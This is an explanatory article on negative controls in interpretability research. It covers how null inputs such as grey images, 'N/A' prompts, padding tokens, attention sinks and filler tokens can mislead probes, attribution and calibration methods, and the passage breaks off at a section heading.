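# Uninformative inputs as negative controls in interpretability

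## Negative controls and the interpretability tools they test

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its tools turn the network's internal numbers into something a person can read, such as a label, a heat map or a sentence. Most of these tools return an answer for any input, including a blank image or an empty prompt, so researchers need a way to find out how much of an answer would have appeared anyway. One way is a negative control, a test run under conditions where the effect sought should be absent. Any positive result is then an artifact, meaning that it comes from the tool, the network's architecture or the test format rather than from the computation it is said to describe.

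*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes a well-known negative control from brain imaging. The researchers ran an ordinary psychology experiment on a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to identify each person's emotion. The scanner divides the volume into small boxes, called voxels, and records a signal from each. In a living brain, this signal follows the supply of oxygenated blood. The analysis compared each voxel's signal during photographs with its signal during rest, and counted the voxel as active if the difference had a probability below 0.001 of arising by chance. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

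The number of tests explains most of this result. At a threshold of 0.001, noise alone should make about eight of 8,064 voxels appear active, and about 130 of the 130,000 in a typical human scan. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, partly because the analysis smooths the image, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like a brain region. Bennett and colleagues repeated the comparison with two standard corrections for multiple testing. One limits the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels, and the other limits the chance of any false positive. Neither correction left any active voxels, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

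The salmon result mattered because researchers were using the same faulty analysis in real studies. In the journal article that followed under nearly the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage*, of which 193 had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had. According to Bennett's own account, which Stanford Law School quoted, the idea arose in early 2008 during preparations for a talk on false positives. Bennett ran the salmon data through the usual processing software and could hardly believe the output. An analysis written specially for fish would not have tested the methods researchers were using.

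A scan that finds no brain activity in a dead salmon is reassuring only if the same scan finds activity in a living person, because a broken scanner would also find nothing in the salmon. Scanning the living person is a positive control, a test where the effect is known to be present, which shows that the method can detect it. For example, the volunteer could watch a flickering pattern, which should activate the visual cortex.

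### What makes a control valid

Epidemiologists, who mostly can't run experiments, have worked out the conditions for a valid negative control more fully than anyone in interpretability. OHDSI's *Chapter 18 Method Validity*, from a handbook on analyzing health records, treats positive and negative controls as questions whose answers the researcher already knows. A negative control must also meet two conditions, which Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) set out in *Negative controls and how to use them*. It must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the bias that the researcher is worried about.

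Suppose a study finds that people vaccinated against influenza die less often in winter. The vaccine may be the reason, or frail people may stay at home and miss their vaccinations. Hospital admission after a fall could serve as a negative control, because frailty causes falls and the vaccine does not prevent them. If vaccinated people also have fewer of these admissions, frailty is probably distorting the main result too. The number of lightning strikes in the district would be a useless control because, although the vaccine does not affect it, neither does frailty.

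The same two conditions apply to a neural network. In a toy example used for the rest of this section, researchers label a component inside an image classifier "dog" because it scores 0.8 on average over dog photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then find that it scores 0.7 on a plain grey image. The grey image contains no dog, which meets the first condition. Whether it meets the other condition, shared bias, depends on the suspected artifact. The grey image can reveal whether the component has a high resting value whatever the image. It would miss a response to fur-like texture, because it has no texture, so a photograph of a carpet would be a better control for that artifact.

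*Cluster failure* (2016) later provided such a case in brain imaging, running 3 million group analyses on scans of resting people for tasks that nobody had performed. With the software set to a false-positive rate of 5%, the standard tests on single voxels stayed within that rate, but the tests on whole clusters of voxels exceeded it. The main cause seems to have been that noise in neighbouring parts of the scan is correlated in a different pattern from the one the software assumed. A dead fish was poorly suited to revealing this problem because it lacks a living brain's background activity.

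Even a carefully chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls*, a discussion of the method's caveats in epidemiology, warns that a control may show a bias that does not affect the main result, or may come out near zero because two biases cancel. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to decide in advance what will count as a null result. In the toy case, that means deciding in advance whether a score of 0.1 on grey is acceptable.

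Researchers can also construct positive controls. Bots and colleagues describe taking a negative control with no true effect and artificially doubling the number of cases among the exposed, so that a sound method should estimate a doubled risk. The equivalent test for the "dog" component would be to paste a dog into the grey image and check that the score rises.

### The tools

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Most interpretability tools read or change this vector.

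A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, they might collect one layer's activations *a* for a thousand photographs, half of them of dogs, and fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*a* + *b*) is close to 1 for dogs and close to 0 otherwise (σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1). If the probe does well on new photographs, that layer's activations contain information about whether a photograph shows a dog, but the network may not use that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties that their training task never required. The probe also cannot return "no answer", since even an activation of all zeros yields σ(*b*).

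Dictionaries need no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual kind of dictionary, learns a large set of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … so that it can approximate each activation as a constant plus *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, with only a few of the coefficients *f* nonzero at any time. Each direction is called a feature. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs on which a feature's coefficient is largest and writes a label. The "dog" component of the toy case is such a feature, and 0.8 and 0.7 are values of its coefficient. Its label is based on the photographs that somebody looked at, which did not include a grey square. Hu and colleagues add that the same activations can be decomposed into other sets of features.

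Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph of a dog, the result might be a heat map that is brightest over the ears. Many of these methods compute the scores by comparing the input with a baseline, a control input that represents absence and is often a black or grey image. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a minimal requirement for such methods. If the input and the control differ in one feature and the network's predictions also differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score, and a feature on which the network does not depend must receive a score of zero. Many methods in use at the time did not meet this requirement.

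In ablation, a researcher overwrites an internal activation with a reference value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, to see how removing that part of the computation changes the output. If changing the "dog" feature from 0.8 to 0 makes the classifier stop answering "dog", the feature mattered for that answer. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the feature didn't matter because, as Hu and colleagues note, later parts of a network can partly compensate for the loss.

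In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour in an intended way. The activation *a* becomes *a* + α*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Adding the "dog" direction while an image classifier processes a picture of a cat might change its answer to "dog". In a language model, the same operation might make the replies more cautious.

Activation verbalizers, the newest of these tools, are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The activation oracles in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) take activations and a plain-language question, such as whether the text was about a dog, and write an answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains one placeholder position for each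 token (a word or piece of a word) of the original text, and the researcher inserts the activation vectors at these positions. This resembles steering, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) distinguishes the two by purpose. In steering, the researcher picks a vector to obtain a behaviour from the model, whereas an oracle receives a vector that the model under study produced and is meant to describe it.

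*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points to text inversion as one possible source of an oracle's fluent answers. In text inversion, the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text, as any reader could. The answer may well be correct, but it wouldn't show what the model had computed beyond the text itself.

### Three jobs for an empty input

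An uninformative, or null, input is one that carries no information about the property under study. It can serve interpretability tools as a test case, a reference point or a replacement. These roles are easy to confuse because researchers use the same grey squares and padding tokens for all three.

When a null input serves as a test case, the researcher runs it through the tool like a real input and examines the output. The grey image produced its 0.7 this way. The right answer was "no dog", so some step between the image and the label is wrong.

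Some attribution methods use the null input as a reference point, or baseline, and guarantee that their attribution scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. The "dog" feature's output is 0.8 for the photograph and 0.7 for the grey image, so the attribution scores across the whole photograph add up to 0.1. If the baseline were a black image with an output of 0, they would add up to 0.8, eight times as much for the same photograph and network.

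Researchers can use the null input, or a piece of it, to replace information they want to remove. For example, they might cover the dog's head with a grey patch to learn what the head contributed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried many replacements, including zeros, random noise, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image itself and shuffled pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a common test of attribution maps that runs the procedure in reverse. The researcher starts from a blurred image, restores its parts in order of their attribution scores, and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. Researchers also replace values inside the network. If they ablate the "dog" feature by setting it to its value on the grey image, it drops only from 0.8 to 0.7, so the ablation removes almost nothing.

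A null input is a negative control in the strict sense only when it serves as a test case, because only then can it produce a result that counts as a failure. When it serves as a reference point or a replacement, the grey image is part of the measuring instrument. If it is not as empty as it looks, the attribution scores or the ablation effect come out too small or too large, with no sign that anything is wrong. All three uses assume that the input is empty for the network and property being studied. Where that assumption is false, a sound tool can fail the test case, and a reference point or replacement can hide a real effect. This is a good reason to run a prospective baseline through the tool as a test case before measuring anything against it.

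### Null inputs and other null controls

Researchers can also leave the input unchanged and remove information elsewhere, by giving the network random weights, shuffling the labels, or replacing a meaningful direction with a random one.

| Control | What changes | What stays fixed | Artifact it can expose | The "dog" case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null input | The image or text | The trained network, the tool, the scoring | An answer that the tool gives whatever the input | The feature scores 0.7 on grey |
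| Random weights | Everything the network learned | The architecture, the inputs, the analysis | Structure that the data or the architecture supplies without training | A dictionary for an untrained copy also has a feature that scores 0.8 on dogs |
| Shuffled labels | The match between examples and labels | The inputs, the activations, the fitting procedure | A fit that would succeed for arbitrary labels | A probe for randomly assigned "dog" labels does nearly as well |
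| Random direction | Where the added vector points | Its length, the layer, the prompts | An effect that any push of that size would have | A random vector turns "cat" into "dog" as often |

The dead salmon was shown informative photographs but had no working brain, so it is closest to the random-weights control rather than a null input. The people scanned at rest for *Cluster failure* are closer to a null input, since they had working brains but no task. Interpretability researchers use the salmon metaphor in its original sense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term for cases where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. It collects such cases for attribution, probes, SAEs and causal methods, including a sentiment probe on a randomised copy of BERT, an early language model.

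A tool can pass one of these controls and fail another. The random-weights control would not explain the feature's 0.7 on grey if training had produced that high resting value. A feature could also be inactive on grey and still score as it does on dogs because of colours and textures that any untrained network passes along. Leavitt and Morcos report that Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many attribution methods drew nearly identical heat maps after all the network's parameters had been reset. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, a program that contains no neural network. They had looked convincing because people also notice edges. A blank image would not have uncovered this because it has no edges.

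Some studies therefore run several controls together. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applied five attribution methods to a standard image classifier, once with randomised weights and once with shuffled input pixels, which preserves the colour values but destroys the shapes. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), on models that read recordings of the brain's electrical activity, uses each control to test one rival explanation. A randomly initialised copy of the model tests whether pretraining contributed anything, and scrambled labels test whether adapting the model to new data depended on correct labels.

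Two easily confused controls use shuffled labels. In the EEG study and in most work on probes, the researcher shuffles the labels used to fit or adapt something on top of an existing model. In the data-randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues, the network itself is trained on shuffled labels, and if an attribution map stays the same, it cannot reflect what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends this check together with weight randomisation, and calls both necessary but neither sufficient.

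An experiment in Eftekharizadeh (2026), *What Would Falsify It?*, shows most clearly how much the choice of control can matter. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert, then explained their choice. This cue raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. To test whether the computation behind the explanation drew on the cue, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the activations that predicted the cue almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). In one model, editing the activations along this direction had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction of matched geometry in all three repetitions, so the result passed the random-direction control. But a second direction, fitted by the same procedure with the cue labels scrambled, reproduced 61 to 76% of the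 effect, so most of the effect could be produced without any information about the cue.

Eftekharizadeh draws a rule from this that is close to the epidemiologists' two conditions. A control should remove the identity of the variable under test and match everything else that could produce the effect, as far as the construction allows. The rule also requires measuring and reporting whatever remains unmatched. In these experiments, one unmatched property was the size of the edits, which differed even between vectors scaled to the same length. A grey image matches a dog photograph in size and file format, but not in brightness, contrast or texture, and it may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Any of these differences could explain the 0.7.

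## When an input is uninformative to a model

The grey image in the toy case counted as a null input because a person sees no dog in it, but the network's response to it may not be neutral. "Empty" can mean at least three things. An input is empty to a person if they find nothing in it that bears on the property under study. It is empty relative to the data if it is statistically independent of the property, so that P(label | input) = P(label). It is empty to the model if the model's output or internal state stays neutral, for example if a two-label classifier gives each label 50%.

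Suppose a language model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the software fills up short reviews with padding tokens. The padding is uninformative to a person. But if angry reviewers write longer reviews, the amount of padding predicts the label, so the padding is informative relative to the data. (Similarly, the outline of a blanked-out region in an image can reveal the hidden object.) The padding may still be uninformative to the model, because the software usually masks it, which stops the other tokens from drawing on it. *VoidPadding* (2026) describes padding that does carry a signal in masked diffusion language models, which write an answer by filling in a canvas of fixed length. These models learn how long an answer should be from the padding after each training answer.

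An input that is uninformative in every other respect can also still be informative to the model. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, drew random words from a hate-speech dataset of tweets and asked the language model GPT-J to label the resulting strings. The strings mean nothing to a reader, and they are independent of the labels because the words were drawn without regard to them. GPT-J still gave the label "hate" a probability of 0.95. When the words came from general English, its predictions favored no label.

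Researchers usually choose a null input because it looks empty to a person. They then treat any bias in the result as an artifact of the tool or the prompt, but the bias may come from the input itself.

### Content-free prompts

In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few solved examples before the question and the model continues the pattern. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two film reviews, "Subpar acting" with the label Negative and "Beautiful film" with the label Positive, followed by the string "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model should give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. The researchers traced such biases to GPT-3 assigning higher probability to labels that are frequent in the prompt, appear near its end, or are common words in the training text. In one test, reversing the order of two examples cut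 accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, uses the null input to correct the answers to real ones. Let **p** be the vector of label probabilities for a real input and **p**_cf the vector for the content-free input. The corrected scores are

**q** = softmax(W**p** + **b**), with W = diag(**p**_cf)⁻¹ and **b** = 0.

The method divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received for "N/A", then chooses the label with the largest result. For example, if GPT-3 scores a review as 58% Positive, the corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 for Positive and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. The threshold for a Positive answer has moved from 50% to 61.8%. Across the tasks Zhao and colleagues tried, the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

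The correction relies on "N/A" being uninformative to the model. Zhao and colleagues compared several content-free inputs, and the results differed considerably.

| Content-free input | Accuracy on film reviews (%) | Accuracy on news topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
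| Average of "N/A", a mask token and the empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| A run of random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |

Every string did better than no correction, but the gain on film reviews ranged from 2.6 to 12.9 points depending on the string. The best string for film reviews, "the man.", did worse than "N/A" on news. If all these strings were equally uninformative to GPT-3, they should have given about the same correction.

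Fei and colleagues found that "N/A" is itself biased towards some labels. Replacing it with a single random English word improved GPT-J's overall results. Calibration divides by the scores for "N/A", and on sentiment tasks this tilted the answers towards positive, so GPT-J must have scored "N/A" as more negative than the prompt alone would explain. On three tweet datasets, with no solved examples in the prompt, calibrating with "N/A" lowered GPT-J's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights all labels equally) from 56.0 to 30.9.

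Their own method replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts, averaging over 20 strings of typical length, and raised the same score to 65.9. These are the strings that GPT-J classified as hateful, so they are much less neutral than "N/A". They work better because they meet the epidemiologists' condition of shared bias. The vocabulary of the tweets pushes GPT-J towards "hate" regardless of a particular tweet's content, and only a null input with the same vocabulary can reveal this.

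A content-free prompt can still be informative when a task compares two texts. In an entailment task, the model decides whether one text follows from another or, in a variant, whether a sentence answers a question. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Batch Calibration* that when both texts are "N/A", the model tends to predict "entailment", apparently because the texts are identical. Random words also failed on the question-and-answer task, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model picks up chance relations between them. They instead subtracted each label's average score over a batch of real inputs. However, if most of the reviews in a batch really are positive, subtracting the average also removes some of the signal.

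In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) retested contextual calibration on newer models, with mixed results. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 6.6 to 11.8 points on yes/no questions and by 8.7 to 11.7 points on entailment, so the matching "N/A"s do not spoil every entailment task. Accuracy fell by 9.5 to 14 points on questions with four options, where the model had needed little correction. On the social science questions, its answers were only 0.038 away from an even spread over the four options, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calibration increased the distance to 0.386. Almost all of that bias came from the null inputs. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points.

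### Padding tokens

A mask normally keeps padding from affecting a language model, but programming errors sometimes leave the mask out. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, imitated this error in ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put between 0 and 128 padding tokens before each prompt and let the models process them as text. To measure the effect on activations, they computed the cosine similarity between each layer's activation with and without the padding (1 means the two vectors point the same way) and averaged it over all layers and 128 prompts.

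Activations drifted most in the two Llama 2 models and the two smallest Qwen models. Output quality fell in mostly the same models. With four or more padding tokens, the Llama 2 models and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen gave much worse answers, as measured by word overlap with reference answers and by similarity of meaning. When asked whether it was human, the smaller Llama 2 model answered sensibly with four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight, and produced word fragments and digits with sixteen. The Gemma models maintained their output quality at every amount of padding.

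The padding contained no information about the prompt, but it disrupted some of these models because padding is normally masked, which made unmasked padding off-distribution. An uninformative input is therefore not always neutral, and a tool that gives a strange result on unmasked padding may be correctly describing a strange internal state.

In image generators, padding can carry information about the prompt. A text-to-image model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model, which uses those vectors to turn noise into a picture. The encoder receives every prompt padded to a fixed length, and the later steps can use the padding like any other token. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested six such models by encoding a prompt together with its padding, and separately encoding an input made only of padding, called clean pads. The test replaced the vectors for the prompt's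 words with those of the clean pads, kept the vectors for the prompt's original padding, and generated an image. If the image still matches the prompt, the padding must hold information about it.

The result depended on how the model was built:

- Stable Diffusion 2 and XL ignore the padding. Their text encoders stayed frozen while the image generator learned.
- LDM and LLaMA-UNet, whose encoders did learn from image generation, store the prompt's meaning in the padding. In LLaMA-UNet, images made from the padding alone matched the prompt better than images made from the words alone.
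- In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the padding leaves the encoder without useful content, and the diffusion model then writes information into it.

For FLUX, images generated from the padding alone had a similarity to the original image of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for clean pads. The padding seemed to hold visual qualities more than subject matter. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the padding alone produced a cosy image that otherwise matched the prompt poorly.

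FLUX's padding would have seemed uninformative in a test at the input, so a researcher who needs a null activation from a later layer has to test it at that layer. Clean pads are safer than padding that has been through the model with a prompt, but they can also become informative. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that individual padding tokens attend to distinct regions of the image when the prompt is empty, so their information probably comes from the image being generated. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports something similar: some tokens meant only to convey an image's class came to encode varied information about the whole image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) extends the idea to the fixed template text around a prompt, mainly in the Qwen-Image models.

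### Attention sinks

An empty prompt is rarely empty in practice. Many language models place a start token before every text, and this token has an unusual role. In each attention head, token *i* collects information from itself and the tokens before it:

**z**_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij **v**_j

Here **v**_j is the vector that token *j* contributes, and the weights α_ij are positive and add up to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads put it on the first token, whose **v** is small, so the sum stays close to zero and the head changes almost nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

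Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the largest Llama 3.1 model puts almost 80% of its attention on the start token for a typical prompt. They argue that such attention sinks keep a deep network from mixing its tokens together too much. They also changed one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the activations of other tokens. It spread much further without the start token, so removing this apparently meaningless token changes how the model processes the rest of the text.

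The activation at a sink is also far from typical. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes "massive activations" there, in which a few coordinates are thousands of times larger than the rest. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep their direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, conclude that these activations produce nearly constant internal states that work like extra parameters of the model. If a researcher probes the start token of an empty prompt, these few coordinates may determine the probe's output.

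Researchers disagree about whether sinks hold information. Some treat the sink as a null position, while others think the model uses it to store information for later. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink encodes structured, global information. In most language models, tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, so a sink at the first token can't hold information about the rest of the prompt. Its contents are the same for every prompt that begins with that token, so they can't distinguish those prompts, though they may be very important to how the model works. Sinks later in the prompt may hold information about the tokens before them, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can become sinks too.

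Newer designs do not reliably remove the problem. A gate that lets a head output nothing removes the need for a sink. DeepSeek-V4 has a separate parameter to absorb surplus attention, yet its first token can still attract a substantial share of attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to three interacting components and concludes that no single mechanism explains sinks everywhere. A start token's role in one model is therefore a poor guide to its role in another.

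### Filler tokens

Some models can use meaningless tokens to compute. To test this, researchers usually have a model answer a problem without written reasoning, but put filler such as dots or a count from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without, and left open whether larger models would. In December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* showed that some did. On fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45% correct without filler to 51% with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text.

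The same filler had very different effects across models. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%, left GPT-4's at about 10%, and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. The filler was equally uninformative in all three cases, both to a person and relative to the data.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied the activations of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts an activation in the middle of the network directly into a predicted token. When a question required adding two facts, the first fact appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before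 the answer. Their decoding procedure, which required no training, recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94% of cases.

One experiment tested whether the model used these values by running two questions that differed in one fact and copying the stored attention vectors at the filler positions from the first run into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The content stored at filler positions therefore depends on the question, unlike the content of a sink at the first token.

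Filler before the question gave no improvement. This fits how a left-to-right language model processes text, since each token can draw only on what comes before it. Null tokens after a text can therefore carry information about it, so a control that uses activations from dots after a prompt may reflect the model's computation on that prompt.

### Nearly blank images

It is not obvious how blank an image must be to count as a null input. Even a uniform image does not stay uniform inside many convolutional networks, because they add a border of zeros. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of image encoder. CLIP maps images and captions into one space, where a high cosine similarity is supposed to mean that they match. DINOv3 does the same for images alone. The researchers started from a white canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, changed one colour value at a time at random,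 and kept a change only if it raised the similarity to a chosen target, such as the caption "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". They allowed 50,000 attempts per target.

The results look like white squares with a few coloured dots. In CLIP, they differ from the blank canvas in only 0.29% of colour values, yet the intended caption ranked first among 1,000 captions in 94.1% of cases. Their average similarity to the caption was 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the class. In DINOv3, where the targets were averages over real photographs, changing 0.61% of the values ranked the intended target first in 85.8% of cases.

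As a control, the researchers changed the same number of values at random. These images matched their targets no better than chance, so stray specks don't make a canvas informative to the model. Black canvases worked less well than white ones, and dense random noise hardly worked at all. The images were also specific to one encoder. When images made for CLIP were tested on DINOv3, the right target ranked first in only 0.6% of cases. In a CLIP model that divides images into larger patches, it ranked first in 1.1%. After mild compression or cropping, most of the images no longer matched their targets.

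An ordinary white square therefore remains a reasonable null image, but looking at it is not enough to establish that it is uninformative to the model. The risk is greatest for null images produced by an optimiser, because a search can find dots that are informative to the model without anyone intending it. The untouched white canvas had an average similarity to the captions of 0.176 in CLIP, about two thirds of the score of a real photograph, but close to zero in DINOv3. A CLIP similarity of 0.176 is therefore not evidence that an image shows what the caption describes.

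### Checking that an input is empty

Comparing several different null inputs can show whether a lean comes from the input or from its surroundings, which a single null input cannot do. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (He, Long and Roy, 2024) averages over a varied set of meaningless symbols, words, phrases and sentences generated by GPT-4, so that no single odd string dominates. The spread across null inputs is as useful as the average. If the model leans towards Positive on "N/A", random letters and random words alike, the prompt or the model is the likely cause. If the lean differs between them, at least some of them carry information for the model. Keeping the null input and changing the prompt, for instance by reversing the order of the examples, also helps separate these causes. But different null inputs can share a fault, as "N/A"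 and random words did in the question-and-answer task, so it helps to include an average over real inputs as well.

Output entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the labels, so a lower value means a stronger lean toward some labels. For label probabilities *p*, it is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which for two labels is highest, at 1 bit, when the split is even. Zhao and colleagues' "N/A" input gives 0.96 bits, and the random words from tweets give 0.29. As a training signal, He and colleagues used a related quantity, the divergence of the output from an even split. They adjusted about 0.1% of a model's parameters until null inputs gave nearly even answers. Training on one batch of null inputs usually helped, but further training made the model worse at real tasks, perhaps because it was learning to answer evenly whatever the input.

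High entropy doesn't prove that an input is uninformative either. A review that calls a film average may also score 50% Positive, although it contains a clear opinion. He and colleagues make the same distinction between null information and neutral sentiment. Some attribution methods use a baseline image selected for its high entropy, so the same ambiguity applies to them.

The output can also look neutral while the internal state is abnormal, which matters for any tool that reads activations. A simple check is to average the activations of a few hundred ordinary inputs at one layer, then compare the null input's distance from that average with a typical ordinary input's distance. Cosine similarity alone, as in the padding experiment, would miss a vector with a normal direction but an enormous length. If the null input lies far outside the ordinary range, a strange answer from a probe may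 only mean that the probe wasn't trained on activations like it. The comparison should also use a single token position, because a start token's normal activation is far from almost all other activations in the model.

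## Probes tested on blank inputs and irrelevant prompt changes

If a probe predicts a property as well from a blank image as from a photograph, the photograph's content can't explain its success. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found this result for pixel position. Their probe had to predict how far across the image each pixel lay, so the correct output for every image was the same gradient from dark to light.

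The probe, a single 3-by-3 filter, read activations from five depths of two image classifiers with frozen weights, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and apply the same weights everywhere. Many people therefore expected them to register what an image contains but not where things are in it. After training the probe on 10,533 photographs, the researchers tested it on other photographs and on black, white and noise images. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true positions, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

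| What the probe read | Photographs | Black | White | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 activations | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| VGG-16 activations | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.873 | 0.591 |
| The image itself, without a network | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The bottom row is a control showing that the probe could not produce the ramp on its own. With blank images, the probe also could not have worked out position from the scene, as a person might from the sky or the ground. With ResNet, the probe did slightly better on blank images than on photographs. Image content seems to interfere with the probe, since the largest errors on photographs fell on objects such as faces, cats and aeroplanes.

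### How a blank image acquires positions

Information about position comes mostly from the edge of the image. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the image, so the network surrounds each layer's input with a border of zeros, called zero-padding. (This is unrelated to the padding tokens of language models.) In a toy example, the input is a row of five black pixels, each filter covers a position and its two neighbours, and every layer adds a zero at each end of the row.

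| Step | What the filter does | Values at the five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Input | – | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1 | Adds the three values, plus a constant of 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Layer 2 | Adds the left value, the centre and twice the right value | 3, 4, 4, 4, 2 |
| Layer 3 | Adds the three values | 7, 11, 12, 10, 6 |

The border of zeros makes no difference in the first layer, because black pixels are also zeros. Adding the constant then raises every position to 1, so the second layer's input differs from the zeros around it. That layer's unequal weights make the left end differ from the right, and the third layer spreads the difference inwards. All five positions then have different values, even though the input was uniform.

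The experiments fit this explanation. When the probe read only the first of VGG's five blocks of layers, the correlation was 0.101, compared with 0.657 for the last block, where edge effects have had more layers to spread. Removing the padding from VGG lowered the overall correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. This drop is only a rough measure of padding's contribution, because a network trained with padding may behave strangely without it. When the probe was used without a network, giving it its own border of zeros raised its correlation from 0.012 to 0.274, and a border two zeros wide raised it to 0.397.

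The results on blank images show that the network contains information about position, but the probe's success is not evidence about the content of the photographs.

Later work casts doubt on the size of the scores. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, repeated the probe experiment with a bell-shaped target instead of the ramp. For VGG-19, the correlation was 0.518 with random weights and 0.142 after training, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.14 across five networks. The architecture can therefore supply position information before training. For trained VGG-19 networks without padding, the average correlation was close to zero but the standard deviation was 0.22, so a single run could easily suggest position information that isn't there.

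Lin and colleagues also built a measure that needs no trained probe. They cut small images out of large satellite photographs, ran the network on each image once with ordinary padding and once with its true surroundings, and averaged the difference in activations. By this measure, the position pattern in VGG-19 was much stronger after training than before, the opposite of what the probe suggested. Almost every kind of padding produced such a pattern. The probe's results are therefore good evidence that position information exists, but not of how much there is or which padding supplies most of it. This weakens the ranking in *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which put zero-padding above three alternatives.

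### Blind spots and background colours

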